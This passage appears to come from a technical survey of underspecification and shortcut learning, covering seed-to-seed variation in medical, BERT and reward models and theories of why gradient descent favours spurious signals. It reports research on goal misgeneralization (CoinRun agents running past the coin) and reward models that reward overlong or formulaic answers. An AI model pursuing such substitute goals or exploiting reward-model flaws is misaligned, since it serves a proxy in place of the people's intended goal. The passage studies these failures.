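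The clean result depends on artificial data. Xu and colleagues also tested MMAudio, a real video-to-audio generator. Rotating the colours of a video changed the type of sound it produced in 54 per cent of cases, but random noise of the same magnitude did so in 65 per cent, so they could not tell whether the generator relied on colour or was sensitive to any disturbance.

### Core signals that are hard to read

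Noise does not by itself create a structural conflict. In the two-signal example, no predictor can get its error below 0.25, but S does not help predict the noise. Noise that obscures the core signal can create one. Suppose fog hides the animal in 5 per cent of the photographs, cows and camels are equally common, and the background matches the animal 99 per cent of the time, in fog or not. In a foggy photograph the background is the only clue, so the best predictor uses it there.

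| Predictor | Error on the iid test | Error where background and animal are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Uses shape, guesses in fog | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Uses shape, and background only in fog | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| Always uses background | 1% | 50% |

With a tolerance of one percentage point, the near-optimal set contains the predictor that always uses the background but not the one that never does. The data therefore require a little reliance on the background and permit total reliance. A constraint that let the model use the background only in foggy photographs would not raise the iid error and would prevent nearly all the harm. A complete ban would add 2.45 points to the iid error and, in this example, would not reduce the harm in the new location any further.

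Xu and colleagues produced a similar result with videos of handwritten digits moving in one of eight directions. The direction determined the sound, and in training each direction had its own colour. When the digits moved a long way in clean images, the network used the motion and remained fully accurate after the colours were randomised. When they moved only a short way in noisy images, its accuracy fell to 21 per cent (guessing would give 12.5). Yet a network trained with the penalty on appearance reached 99.5 per cent on the same noisy videos, so the motion was still enough in almost every case. Its squared error on ordinary test videos was somewhat higher (0.0049 against 0.0015), which suggests that the colour did add a little information, but the ordinary network relied on colour far more than it needed to.

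### The agent that runs past the coin

The same ambiguity can affect what a system appears to aim for. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The player is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so it learns from rewards instead of labels, and the only reward is for collecting the coin.

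Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

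In the training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going to the end earn the same reward. The coin's location is the core signal, and the end of the level is the spurious one. Langosco and colleagues connect the result to underspecification. As in the audio-video experiment, the behaviour was consistent across seeds, so comparing runs would not have exposed the ambiguity.

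Langosco and colleagues examined two components of a single agent, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The two had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same training experience. The critic had learned to associate reward with the end wall, and gave its highest estimates to positions beside it whether or not a coin was there. The actor had learned to move right. When the wall was made passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

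When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it, and larger percentages strengthened the effect. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and found that agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level even when the training coins were spread over only its last 20 per cent. Agents trained with the coin always at the end earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they had been hitting coins by accident.

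Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured how little such an agent seeks the coin. Their agent collected 59.1 per cent of randomly placed coins, against 55.5 per cent for a program that only cycled through rightward moves and jumps. They then used unlabelled images from the new levels to derive two candidate goals, and a person chose the right one. After further training towards that goal, the agent collected 71.7 per cent. The method is proprietary and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, but the only added information about the goal was the person's choice between two options.

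The 2 per cent figure does not carry over to other tasks. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, varying the cheese's position within a region around one corner. The agent continued to use location as a cue until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples, and shields for protection against monsters, in 25-step episodes during which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, although it had never been rewarded for collecting them. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not keep collecting shields once the monsters were gone.

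In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and the intended and substitute goals conflict in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most α on average, so it is in the near-optimal set if α is no larger than the tolerance ε. The theorem proves that such an agent exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

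Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in three simple mazes with different values of α. Ordinary training produced the intended goal once α reached about 1 per cent in one maze and about 10 per cent in the other two. Methods that train more often on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score mostly worked with fewer conflicting levels. When the training levels included no conflicting ones, these methods had none to repeat. One method still succeeded, but only when the researchers let it edit levels in ways that could create the conflict.

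## Identically trained models that rely on the same signal to different degrees

The CoinRun agents and the audio-video networks failed in the same way from every random seed, but many other systems vary between seeds. When researchers retrain them and change only the seed, the new model does as well as the old one on the ordinary test but relies more, or less, on a signal that its builders would prefer it to ignore. This variation is the main evidence that D'Amour and colleagues offer for their claim about constraints. It also goes beyond existence proofs such as the one by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, because ordinary training produced every model being compared.

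### The retraining experiment

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues used the same procedure in every field they studied. They trained a set of predictors with the same data, architecture and training settings, but varied one small component that has no practical effect on the held-out iid score. This was usually the random seed, though in one case they also varied a building block of the network. They then checked that the predictors' scores were nearly equal and ran the same stress tests on all of them.

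They then compared the spread of the stress-test scores with the spread of the iid scores. This comparison can mislead when the stress test is small. An accuracy of about 75 per cent has a standard error of 3 percentage points on a subgroup of 200 photographs, against 0.4 points on a test set of 10,000. Equally good predictors can therefore have more widely spread scores on the subgroup by chance alone, although the effect is smaller if they tend to make mistakes on the same photographs.

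A large spread would be easy to handle if the iid score predicted it, because a team could keep the predictor with the best iid score. D'Amour and colleagues therefore checked how closely the two scores were related. They also looked for a pattern in the differences, because predictors that depend on different signals should disagree in a consistent direction on the same kind of input, whereas random errors would show no such pattern.

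It is easy to train models with nearly equal iid scores. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model with 300 million parameters (adjustable weights) five times under each of three conditions. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. A difference of 0.008 in loss changes the probability the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) by less than 1 per cent. Either source of randomness alone produced almost as much variation as both together, which fits earlier findings that a very small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation between runs.

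D'Amour and Heller describe an experiment with photographs in which fifty networks of a standard type, ResNet-50, had practically the same accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled images. Their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more on some tests that used copies of the images with pixelation, blur or altered contrast, and a network's accuracy on one kind of altered image could poorly predict its accuracy on another. A much larger model, pretrained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when only the seed of its last training stage changed. Networks that detect diabetic eye disease also differed more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than their ordinary test scores suggested.

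These tests show that training does not determine how the networks behave on unfamiliar images. They provide less evidence about reliance on a signal, because pixelation could not have helped a network as a cue during training.

### Hospital routines in a model of kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It is common among hospital patients, and early treatment can improve the outcome, so a timely warning would help doctors. D'Amour and colleagues retrained an existing model that predicts the injury, and studied its estimates of the risk within the next 48 hours. They trained it on the de-identified records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which list laboratory results, medications, vital signs and diagnoses in six-hour blocks.

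The model is a recurrent neural network, which reads a record block by block and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The network's cell is the component that updates this summary. D'Amour and colleagues trained the network from five seeds with each of three cell types (SRU, UGRNN and LSTM), producing 15 networks.

Doctors diagnose kidney injury from the level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Most patients have their creatinine measured in the morning as part of a broad routine panel of tests. When doctors want to watch a patient more closely, they order extra measurements at other hours, often with a smaller panel. A creatinine test at three in the morning with few other tests therefore suggests that the patient is at risk, whatever the result. Kidney injury itself was about equally common at all times of day.

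The time of day of a laboratory order and the mix of tests in it are operational signals, which reflect how a hospital works, while the creatinine level is a physiological signal. Routines differ between hospitals and change over time, so a model that depends on operational signals may do badly in a new hospital or after a staffing change. But an order, like the ink beside a mole, may also reflect a judgement that the test values do not contain, so a team could not know in advance whether accurate prediction requires some reliance on the order.

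To measure this reliance, D'Amour and colleagues altered the test records in two ways. In the first, they shifted each patient's whole record by a fixed number of hours, so that morning tests, for example, appeared to have taken place at night. In the second, they shifted the record and also removed every blood test not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. They reasoned that a network's predictions should stay the same if it used only the physiological signals.

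The shift is the cleaner test because it leaves every measured value intact. Removing blood tests hides which tests were ordered, but it also removes values that may carry real information about the patient's health. Some of the accuracy lost after both changes could therefore come from missing physiological information.

The networks did worse on the altered records, and their scores were more spread out, especially after both changes. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for how common the condition is. It combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases that trigger an alarm, across all alarm thresholds. A perfect score is 100. The table gives the range across five seeds after both changes.

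| Type of cell | Lowest and highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| SRU | 33.46 to 33.99 | 0.53 |
| UGRNN | 34.08 to 34.77 | 0.69 |
| LSTM | 34.76 to 35.21 | 0.45 |
| All 15 networks | 33.46 to 35.21 | 1.75 |

Most of the variation in scores is between cell types. The ranges for the three types hardly overlap, and within each type, changing the seed changes the score by at most 0.7 points. The cell type is part of the model specification, so a difference between an SRU network and an LSTM network does not show that either specification leaves the degree of reliance on the signal undetermined.

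The text of the 2020 version of the paper gives a baseline range of 34.59 to 36.61 on the unaltered test, a spread of 2.02. If that were right, the changes would have reduced the spread, contradicting the paper's own conclusion. An appendix table gives the unaltered scores separately for each part of the day, and the networks' averages run from about 35.4 to 36.5. An average over parts of the day need not equal the overall score, but that difference in method can hardly explain a gap of 0.8 points at the lower end, so 34.59 is probably a mistake. With the appendix figures, the spread grew from about 1.1 before the changes to 1.75 after.

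Even so, the spread due to the seed alone after the changes (0.45 to 0.69) was smaller than the spread across all 15 networks before them, so the overall scores are weak evidence that the seed changes reliance on hospital routines.

Individual predictions provide better evidence. D'Amour and colleagues compared the predictions of two LSTM networks, which differed only in their random seeds, at the times when creatinine was measured in each patient record. Both networks' risk estimates changed considerably when the researchers changed the time or the set of tests, but one network was far more sensitive. When the researchers moved the same early-morning measurements to different hours, the distribution of that network's estimates differed considerably from hour to hour. Two networks with similar overall scores can therefore depend on the time of day to very different degrees.

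The changes in risk were often large enough to move a patient across a network's threshold for classing them as at risk, which reversed its decision. Across the different shifts, one network reversed about 19,900 decisions and the other about 20,900. Both networks reversed the same decision about the same patient at the same time in only about 6,900 cases, so roughly two thirds of each network's reversals did not occur in the other. In a hospital, a reversal could mean that a warning came late or not at all because of when a nurse drew blood.

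Some of the mismatch may have a cause other than different reliance. A decision reverses most easily when the estimated risk was already close to the threshold, and two networks with slightly different estimates would have different patients near it. They would therefore reverse some different decisions even if both relied on the hour to exactly the same extent. One would need to compare the reversals with the number of patients on whom the networks disagree before any change. The difference in sensitivity doesn't have this problem, because it concerns the size of the changes, not whether they cross the threshold.

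The patient-level comparison therefore supports D'Amour and colleagues' view that the extent of the reliance is underspecified. But all 15 networks relied on hospital routines to some degree, since even the best score after both changes (35.21) was below the lowest average before them (about 35.4). As an example of an accurate network that ignores these routines, D'Amour and colleagues point to one that they retrained without the timestamp, which the section on constraints that name the unwanted signal covers.

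### Gender and occupation in BERT

Researchers can vary the seed at two stages of training a language model. Developers first pretrain the network on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples of a particular task. D'Amour and colleagues worked with BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018 that learns to fill in missing words during pretraining. They pretrained it five times on the same text with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times on each task, producing 100 predictors per task.

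In one task, the predictor reads two sentences and rates how similar their meanings are. The correlation between its ratings and those of people ranged from 0.87 to 0.90 across the 100 predictors. To find out whether the predictors used gender, the researchers compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking", "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". For each occupation they computed a gap:

gap = similarity(woman, occupation) − similarity(man, occupation)

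The gap should be zero for a predictor that does not link the occupation with a gender. D'Amour and colleagues then correlated the gaps with the share of women in each occupation from US labour statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across predictors.

They repeated the test on a task in which the predictor decides which of two people a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 0.960 to 0.965, while the correlation with the labour statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A predictor's accuracy was only weakly related to its gender correlation in both tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. A predictor therefore did not need a strong link between gender and occupation to be accurate.

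The correlation is a limited measure because it does not depend on the size of the gaps. If all of a predictor's gaps shrank to a hundredth of their size, gender would hardly affect its ratings, but its correlation with the labour statistics would stay the same. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore describes how closely the gaps follow the labour statistics, not reliance as defined by swapping a signal. The researchers also plotted the gaps of two predictors against the statistics, and the slopes, which do depend on the size of the gaps, differed markedly.

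The differences were also systematic. Among 20 fine-tunings of one pretrained network, the largest pattern of disagreement was related to gender stereotypes. Predictors at one end treated "man" and "nurse" or "woman" and "carpenter" as a poor match, while those at the other end did not. In the pronoun task, predictors that shared a pretraining run tended to have similar gender correlations. A developer who downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it 20 times would therefore see only part of the variation, because all 20 models would share one pretraining seed.

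The inference task tests a different shortcut. The predictor reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the usual training data, when the second sentence follows from the first, it tends to repeat many of its words. A predictor can therefore score well by counting shared words, but it would then go wrong on a pair such as "the nurse thanked the driver" and "the driver thanked the nurse", where the words are the same but the second sentence does not follow. The HANS test consists of pairs constructed so that shared words do not indicate the right answer.

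On ordinary test pairs from the same kinds of text as the training data, all 100 predictors scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent. Scores varied much more on HANS and on a second collection of stress tests, which adds spelling errors or meaningless phrases. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected these scores, and the ordinary score was little help in predicting them. Results on different stress tests were mostly unrelated, except where two tests targeted the same weakness. Training evidently does not determine many aspects of the predictors' behaviour.

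### Reward models that agree until developers use them

Chatbot developers use reward models to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. They train a reward model on pairs of answers from which a person has chosen the better one, then use its scores to steer a language model. This changes the answers the language model writes, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Its training data might not determine how it should score them.

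Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the retraining experiment on reward models. The group included D'Amour and Heller, so the study extends their earlier work more than it independently checks it. The researchers pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned every version five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were to judge summaries of Reddit posts, to judge the helpfulness of a digital assistant's replies, and to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source. The table gives mean accuracy on held-out data, with standard deviation across the 25 models.

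| Parameters | Quality of summaries | Helpfulness | Consistency with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. With 16 answers to choose from, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time. This held at every model size, for both Reddit summaries and helpful replies.

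This is less alarming than it sounds, because two reward models that chose at random would differ in 15 cases out of 16, and when several answers are about equally good it hardly matters which one a model keeps. Eisenstein and colleagues got a more telling result when they took the answers that one reward model had kept and had the others score them. Reward models from a different pretraining gave these answers significantly lower scores than reward models from the same pretraining did. The original high scores therefore depended partly on something specific to one pretraining. The gap did not disappear in the larger models.

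As the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write high-scoring Reddit summaries, pairs of reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the new summaries. Agreement fell furthest when the penalty for departing from the original language model was weak, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those that shared one.

A simpler version of the experiment is harder to interpret. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from the language model Gemma-2B on the same preference data with the same settings. They had all ten score one correct answer to a question about who created Superman, and the scores varied widely. But the usual training formula depends only on differences between scores. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, and σ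 is a function that turns any number into a probability, the formula is

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) )

Adding the same constant to a reward model's scores for every answer to a question doesn't change its preferences, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Two models could therefore give the same answer very different scores and still agree completely about which answers are better. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Without such a constraint, comparing the models' rankings is safer than comparing their raw scores.

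The reward models also shared some errors. In one example, every model in a group gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question. Language models trained on these scores wrote summaries that were too long when the goal was quality and too short when the goal was consistency with the source. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. A comparison between seeds can't detect a preference for length if all the reward models have it. (The section on constraints for signals that nobody knows in advance takes up whether averaging several models helps.)

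### Later experiments on language models

Fine-tuning often weakens a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined how much this effect depends on the random seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on the Dolly instruction dataset, had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Part of that difference may come from randomness in how the model generated its answers rather than in its training. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful with every seed, and only the size of the effect varied.

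*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured the precision of its own comparisons by repeating one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds. It kept the benchmark fixed and had the model always give its most probable output, so any difference between runs had to come from training. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the usually reported error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

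Variation between identical runs makes it harder to show that a constraint works. Suppose a team trains n models with the constraint and n without it, and the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of s. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of s√(2/n). The team needs eight runs of each kind for a true difference of s to equal two standard errors, and 32 of each for a difference of s/2. Few teams train that many. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, and it uses three seeds itself.

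*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much language models' next-word probabilities differ between seeds over the course of training. The models first became more alike and then diverged sharply. In the last phase they slowly converged again, with larger models converging faster and smaller ones not converging at all. Agreement remained weaker on rare words, and on words such as nouns and verbs, than on frequent words and grammatical ones like "the". The result suggests that scale makes ordinary predictions more stable across seeds. It doesn't settle whether reliance on a particular signal also becomes more stable, because every experiment in this section began with models that already did about equally well on ordinary data.

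In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin (2024) tested for spurious gender links in models released up to early 2024, from BERT to GPT-4 Turbo. The test sentences gave no clue to gender, as in "In 1953, [blank] was a teenager", and McMilin measured how likely each model was to fill the gap with "he" or "she" as the year or country changed. The strength of these links depended little on model size, which varied more than a thousandfold. The type of post-training seemed to matter more. Because the study compared single finished models that differed in many respects, it cannot isolate the effect of the random seed. It does suggest that increasing model size alone will not necessarily remove such links.

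The most detailed recent study of pretraining seeds is by Yang and Park. They pretrained 278 small networks, which had nearly equal losses but differed greatly in how well they did on a later task about angles between cities. They fine-tuned seven of them with 14 seeds each. For networks that had clearly done well or badly, changing the fine-tuning seed affected the result much less than changing the pretraining seed had. Only the borderline networks' results changed a good deal.

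They also tested whether some starting weights were better than others regardless of data order. They took ten runs and combined the starting weights of each with the data orders of the others. A run's original result did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights. A team that finds a good seed therefore cannot expect good results from reusing only its starting weights or only its data order.

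Yang and Park then located the difference inside the networks. They continued pretraining two poor networks while pulling one layer's activations towards those of a good network, and did the same during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the test that mixed cities from both regions rose to 0.28 and 0.27, having been no better than in networks that had failed to generalise. Training the poor networks to copy the good network's outputs did not help (0.07), even though their most probable next token then matched the good network's 83 to 84 per cent of the time. Networks can therefore behave similarly on ordinary data but differ internally in a way that becomes visible only after further training.

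The same transfer worked in Pythia, a family of real language models with published versions from several seeds. In the 160-million-parameter model, copying the internal representation of a stronger seed gave an accuracy of 0.40 on unfamiliar questions that combine two facts, compared with 0.26 in a control. In the 410-million-parameter model, the transfer beat the control in 22 of 24 settings that used the deeper layers. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the experiments concern the ability to generalise more than reliance on one identified cue.

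### How much of the range retraining can reveal

When two equally accurate predictors from the same class rely on a signal to different degrees, neither the data nor the architecture requires the greater reliance. For sentence similarity in BERT, a developer could therefore reduce the gender correlation from 0.7 to about 0.3 with no real loss of accuracy. None of the 100 predictors came close to 0, so the results do not show that a correlation of 0 is possible.

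Identically trained models can easily differ in how much they rely on a signal even when accuracy requires all of them to rely on it somewhat. In the earlier fog example, a network had to use the background in foggy photographs to be accurate. Networks trained from different seeds could range from using the background only in those photographs to using it in every photograph, and the team might wrongly take this variation as a sign that no reliance was necessary. Likewise, every accurate version of the kidney model could need a little of the information carried by hospital routines, even if most of that information is unnecessary.

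The share of the range that a set of runs covers depends partly on the number of runs. Only 15 of Yang and Park's 278 networks (5.4 per cent) reached an accuracy of 0.30 on the mixed questions, and only 3 reached 0.40. If a team trained n networks in the same way, the probability that none would reach 0.30 is (1 − 0.054)ⁿ. This is 76 per cent for five networks, the number of seeds per cell type in the kidney study, and 44 per cent for 15. The team would need about 54 runs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one network that reached 0.30, and about 276 for the same chance of one that reached 0.40.

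More runs do not show the full range of reliance on a signal if the training procedure rules out part of that range. In the audio-video experiment of Xu and colleagues, new seeds made almost no difference, but a penalty on the unwanted signal removed nearly all the error. The reward models may all have favored length for a similar reason, or the preference data may reward length so consistently that an accurate model has to use it. Retraining with new seeds cannot distinguish these explanations.

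Variation between seeds can also make low reliance look easier to achieve than it is. Stress tests contain a limited number of examples, so the predictor with the lowest measured reliance among 100 probably ranks lowest partly by luck. A team can correct for this by choosing the predictor on one half of the stress-test examples and measuring its reliance on the other half. The team should also test the chosen predictor for reliance on other signals, because the BERT predictors that did well on one stress test of inference often did no better than average on the rest.

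## Why training often settles on the spurious signal

When the data permit several degrees of reliance on a signal, gradient descent reaches some of them much more easily than others. This inductive bias can be so strong that every random seed gives nearly the same result, as in the audio-video experiment of Xu and colleagues. The bias often favours the spurious signal, and researchers disagree about why.

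### How the size of an input affects reliance

In the two-signal example, the weights on C and S had to add up to one. Suppose instead that the model has a separate weight for each signal, that both weights start at zero, and that the model receives S multiplied by a number B:

f(C, S) = w₁C + w₂(BS)

S still equals C in every training example, so every pair of weights with w₁ + Bw₂ = 1 fits equally well. The weight on the spurious signal, previously called a, is now Bw₂.

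Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The weight w₂ therefore grows B times as fast as w₁. Since it also multiplies an input B times as large, the contribution of S to the output grows B² times as fast as that of C. Training stops when the two contributions add up to one, at

a = B² / (1 + B²)

This pair has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the pairs that fit, because a larger input needs a smaller weight to have the same effect.

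| Scale of S (B) | a | Reliance on S | Error if S reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 6.1 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 8.8 | 4.17 |

All four predictors have the same iid error of 0.25. The scale can depend on something as trivial as the choice of units, since recording a length in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies the number by ten. Repetition has a similar effect. If nine pixels carry S and one carries C, the contribution of S grows nine times as fast as that of C, and a is 0.9. In many photographs, the background fills more pixels than the animal.

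The result also depends on the rule for updating the weights. Adam, an alternative to gradient descent, divides each weight's gradient by its usual size. In the simplest version, every weight moves by the same amount and only the direction depends on the gradient. Then w₁ and w₂ grow equally fast, and a is B/(1 + B), or 0.91 instead of 0.99 when B is 10. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a matching result for linear classifiers, in which gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights and Adam tends towards the one whose largest weight is smallest.

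### A shortcut that is wrong one time in ten

In the example, nothing in the data counts against S. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a case that is harder to explain, in which the core signal determines the label and the shortcut is sometimes wrong. A linear model receives 300 inputs. The core signal is the label itself (+1 or −1). The shortcut matches the label 90 per cent of the time, and its value is multiplied by 10. The other 298 inputs are random noise. A model that put all its weight on the core signal would never make a mistake.

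After training on 1,000 examples with the usual classification loss, the model classified every training example correctly. But it scored under 40 per cent on test data in which the shortcut was wrong 90 per cent of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. On new examples, its accuracy was about 90 per cent where the shortcut was right and about 30 per cent where it was wrong.

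Those two figures imply an accuracy of about 84 per cent on fresh data from the training distribution, well below the 100 per cent achievable with the core signal. This model is therefore outside the near-optimal set. An ordinary iid test would have shown this, but the training data could not, because both solutions fit them perfectly.

### Why the largest margin can favour the shortcut

Puli and colleagues trace the failure to the loss. For a label y of +1 or −1 and an output f(x), the margin is m = y f(x), which is positive when the model is right and larger when it is more confident. The loss on one example is

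log(1 + e^(−m))

Logistic loss is never zero, so once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by enlarging the weights. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins account for nearly all the remaining loss. The direction of the weights gradually approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

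This can favour the shortcut. Suppose, for example, that only one of the 1,000 training examples is an exception. Using the core signal alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut input is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the sum. That weight gives 999 examples a margin of 1 and the exception a margin of −1.

The model can fit the exception by memorising its noise. The 298 noise values of that example form a pattern that no other example shares, and their squares add up to about 298. If the model sets its noise weights to this pattern multiplied by the label's sign and by 2/298, the margin of the exception rises by 2, to the required 1. The squares of these weights add up to 4/298, or about 0.013. On every other example, the same weights change the margin by a random amount, typically about 0.12, and slightly larger weights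 make up for the cases where the change is negative. The sum of squared weights stays below 0.05, compared with 1 for the core signal. On a new exception, the memorised noise does not help and the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Memorising k exceptions with d inputs adds about 4k/d to the squared norm of the weights, so the argument is strongest when exceptions are rare and there are many inputs. Puli and colleagues prove that in such cases, if the shortcut is also large enough, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core signal and misclassifies at least half of new exceptions.

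The experiment shows that shortcut learning can occur in a model with fewer weights than training examples, although many researchers had blamed it on having more. The model had 300 weights for 1,000 examples. The theorem also covers such models, but the constants in its proof require more than five million inputs for each exception. The experiment had only 300 inputs and about 100 exceptions. At that size, simply combining the shortcut with memorised noise would give an objective value of about 1.3, which is worse than using the core signal alone. The proof therefore identifies a mechanism but does not fully explain the experiment.

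### Requiring equal margins

Suppose training had to give every example the same margin, not just a margin of at least 1. Weight on the shortcut would raise the margin of most examples and lower that of the exceptions, and weight on noise would change each margin by a different amount. With more examples than weights, these differences cannot cancel out. Puli and colleagues prove that the only linear solution with equal margins uses the core signal alone.

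They tested four losses that push margins towards a common value, an approach they call margin control. The simplest, which other researchers had introduced earlier under the name spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on large outputs:

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ f(x)²

With λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2, so increasing the margin beyond that no longer reduces the loss. The other three versions of margin control also raise the loss once a margin passes some threshold. On the linear task, all four versions did better than ordinary training. A neural network trained on the same task did worse than chance with the ordinary loss and reached 100 per cent accuracy with margin control.

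The next experiments used three standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the model tells water birds from land birds, and the background usually matches the bird. In CelebA, it decides whether a celebrity has blond hair, which is correlated with gender. In CivilComments, it detects toxicity, which is correlated with mentions of certain demographic groups. The score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious signal for which the model is least accurate. The table also includes two methods that use more compute, first training a model to guess which examples are exceptions.

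| | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Settings chosen with labels for the spurious signal** | | | |
| Ordinary loss | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Two-stage methods | 75.2 to 81.1 | 68.0 to 71.7 | 68.8 to 69.9 |
| Margin control | 79.4 to 82.8 | 75.9 to 80.5 | 67.8 to 69.9 |
| **Settings chosen without such labels** | | | |
| Ordinary loss | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Two-stage methods | 53.3 to 67.8 | 60.0 to 71.7 | 53.4 to 61.4 |
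| Margin control | 70.3 to 76.7 | 74.5 to 78.7 | 65.6 to 67.8 |

Every margin-control loss beat the ordinary loss on every dataset, although each figure averages only two seeds. But the worst group still had an error rate of 17 per cent or more, so equalising margins did not remove the reliance on the spurious signal.

### Simple signals and signals that are easy to learn

Another explanation is that gradient descent finds simple rules first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a signal's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary based on it needs to separate the classes. They built datasets in which every input was enough on its own to determine the label, but one separated the classes at a single cut-off and the others needed several. The trained networks used only the simplest input. Scrambling it reduced performance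 to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. The networks used only the simplest input even in datasets where it predicted the label less well than the others.

This seems to contradict the margin account, because the networks learned a boundary that ran close to the training examples, when one that used all the inputs would have stayed further away. However, Puli and colleagues' maximum-margin result is about linear models, and the relation between weight size and distance in the input is less direct in a network with several layers. A preference for simple rules cannot explain the linear task, where a single cut-off is enough to use either the shortcut or the core signal. Puli and colleagues also object that such a preference early in training does not explain why the network fails to learn the better signal later.

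*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a two-layer network trained on labels that depend on whether two inputs are equal or different, so neither input is informative by itself. A third input agrees with the label in most examples. The paper proves that the network learns the third input first and exponentially fast. The network then classifies most examples confidently, which leaves little loss to drive further learning, and the core signal remains suppressed. By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples that fit the shortcut and zero on the exceptions, although the same amount of data would have been enough to learn the core signal without the shortcut.

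Their proof requires exceptions to become rarer as the number of inputs grows. When the share of exceptions stayed fixed, simulations suggested that the network eventually learned the core signal as well, without forgetting the shortcut. This fits the results of Xu and colleagues, whose networks overcame the shortcut with longer training unless the correlation was perfect.

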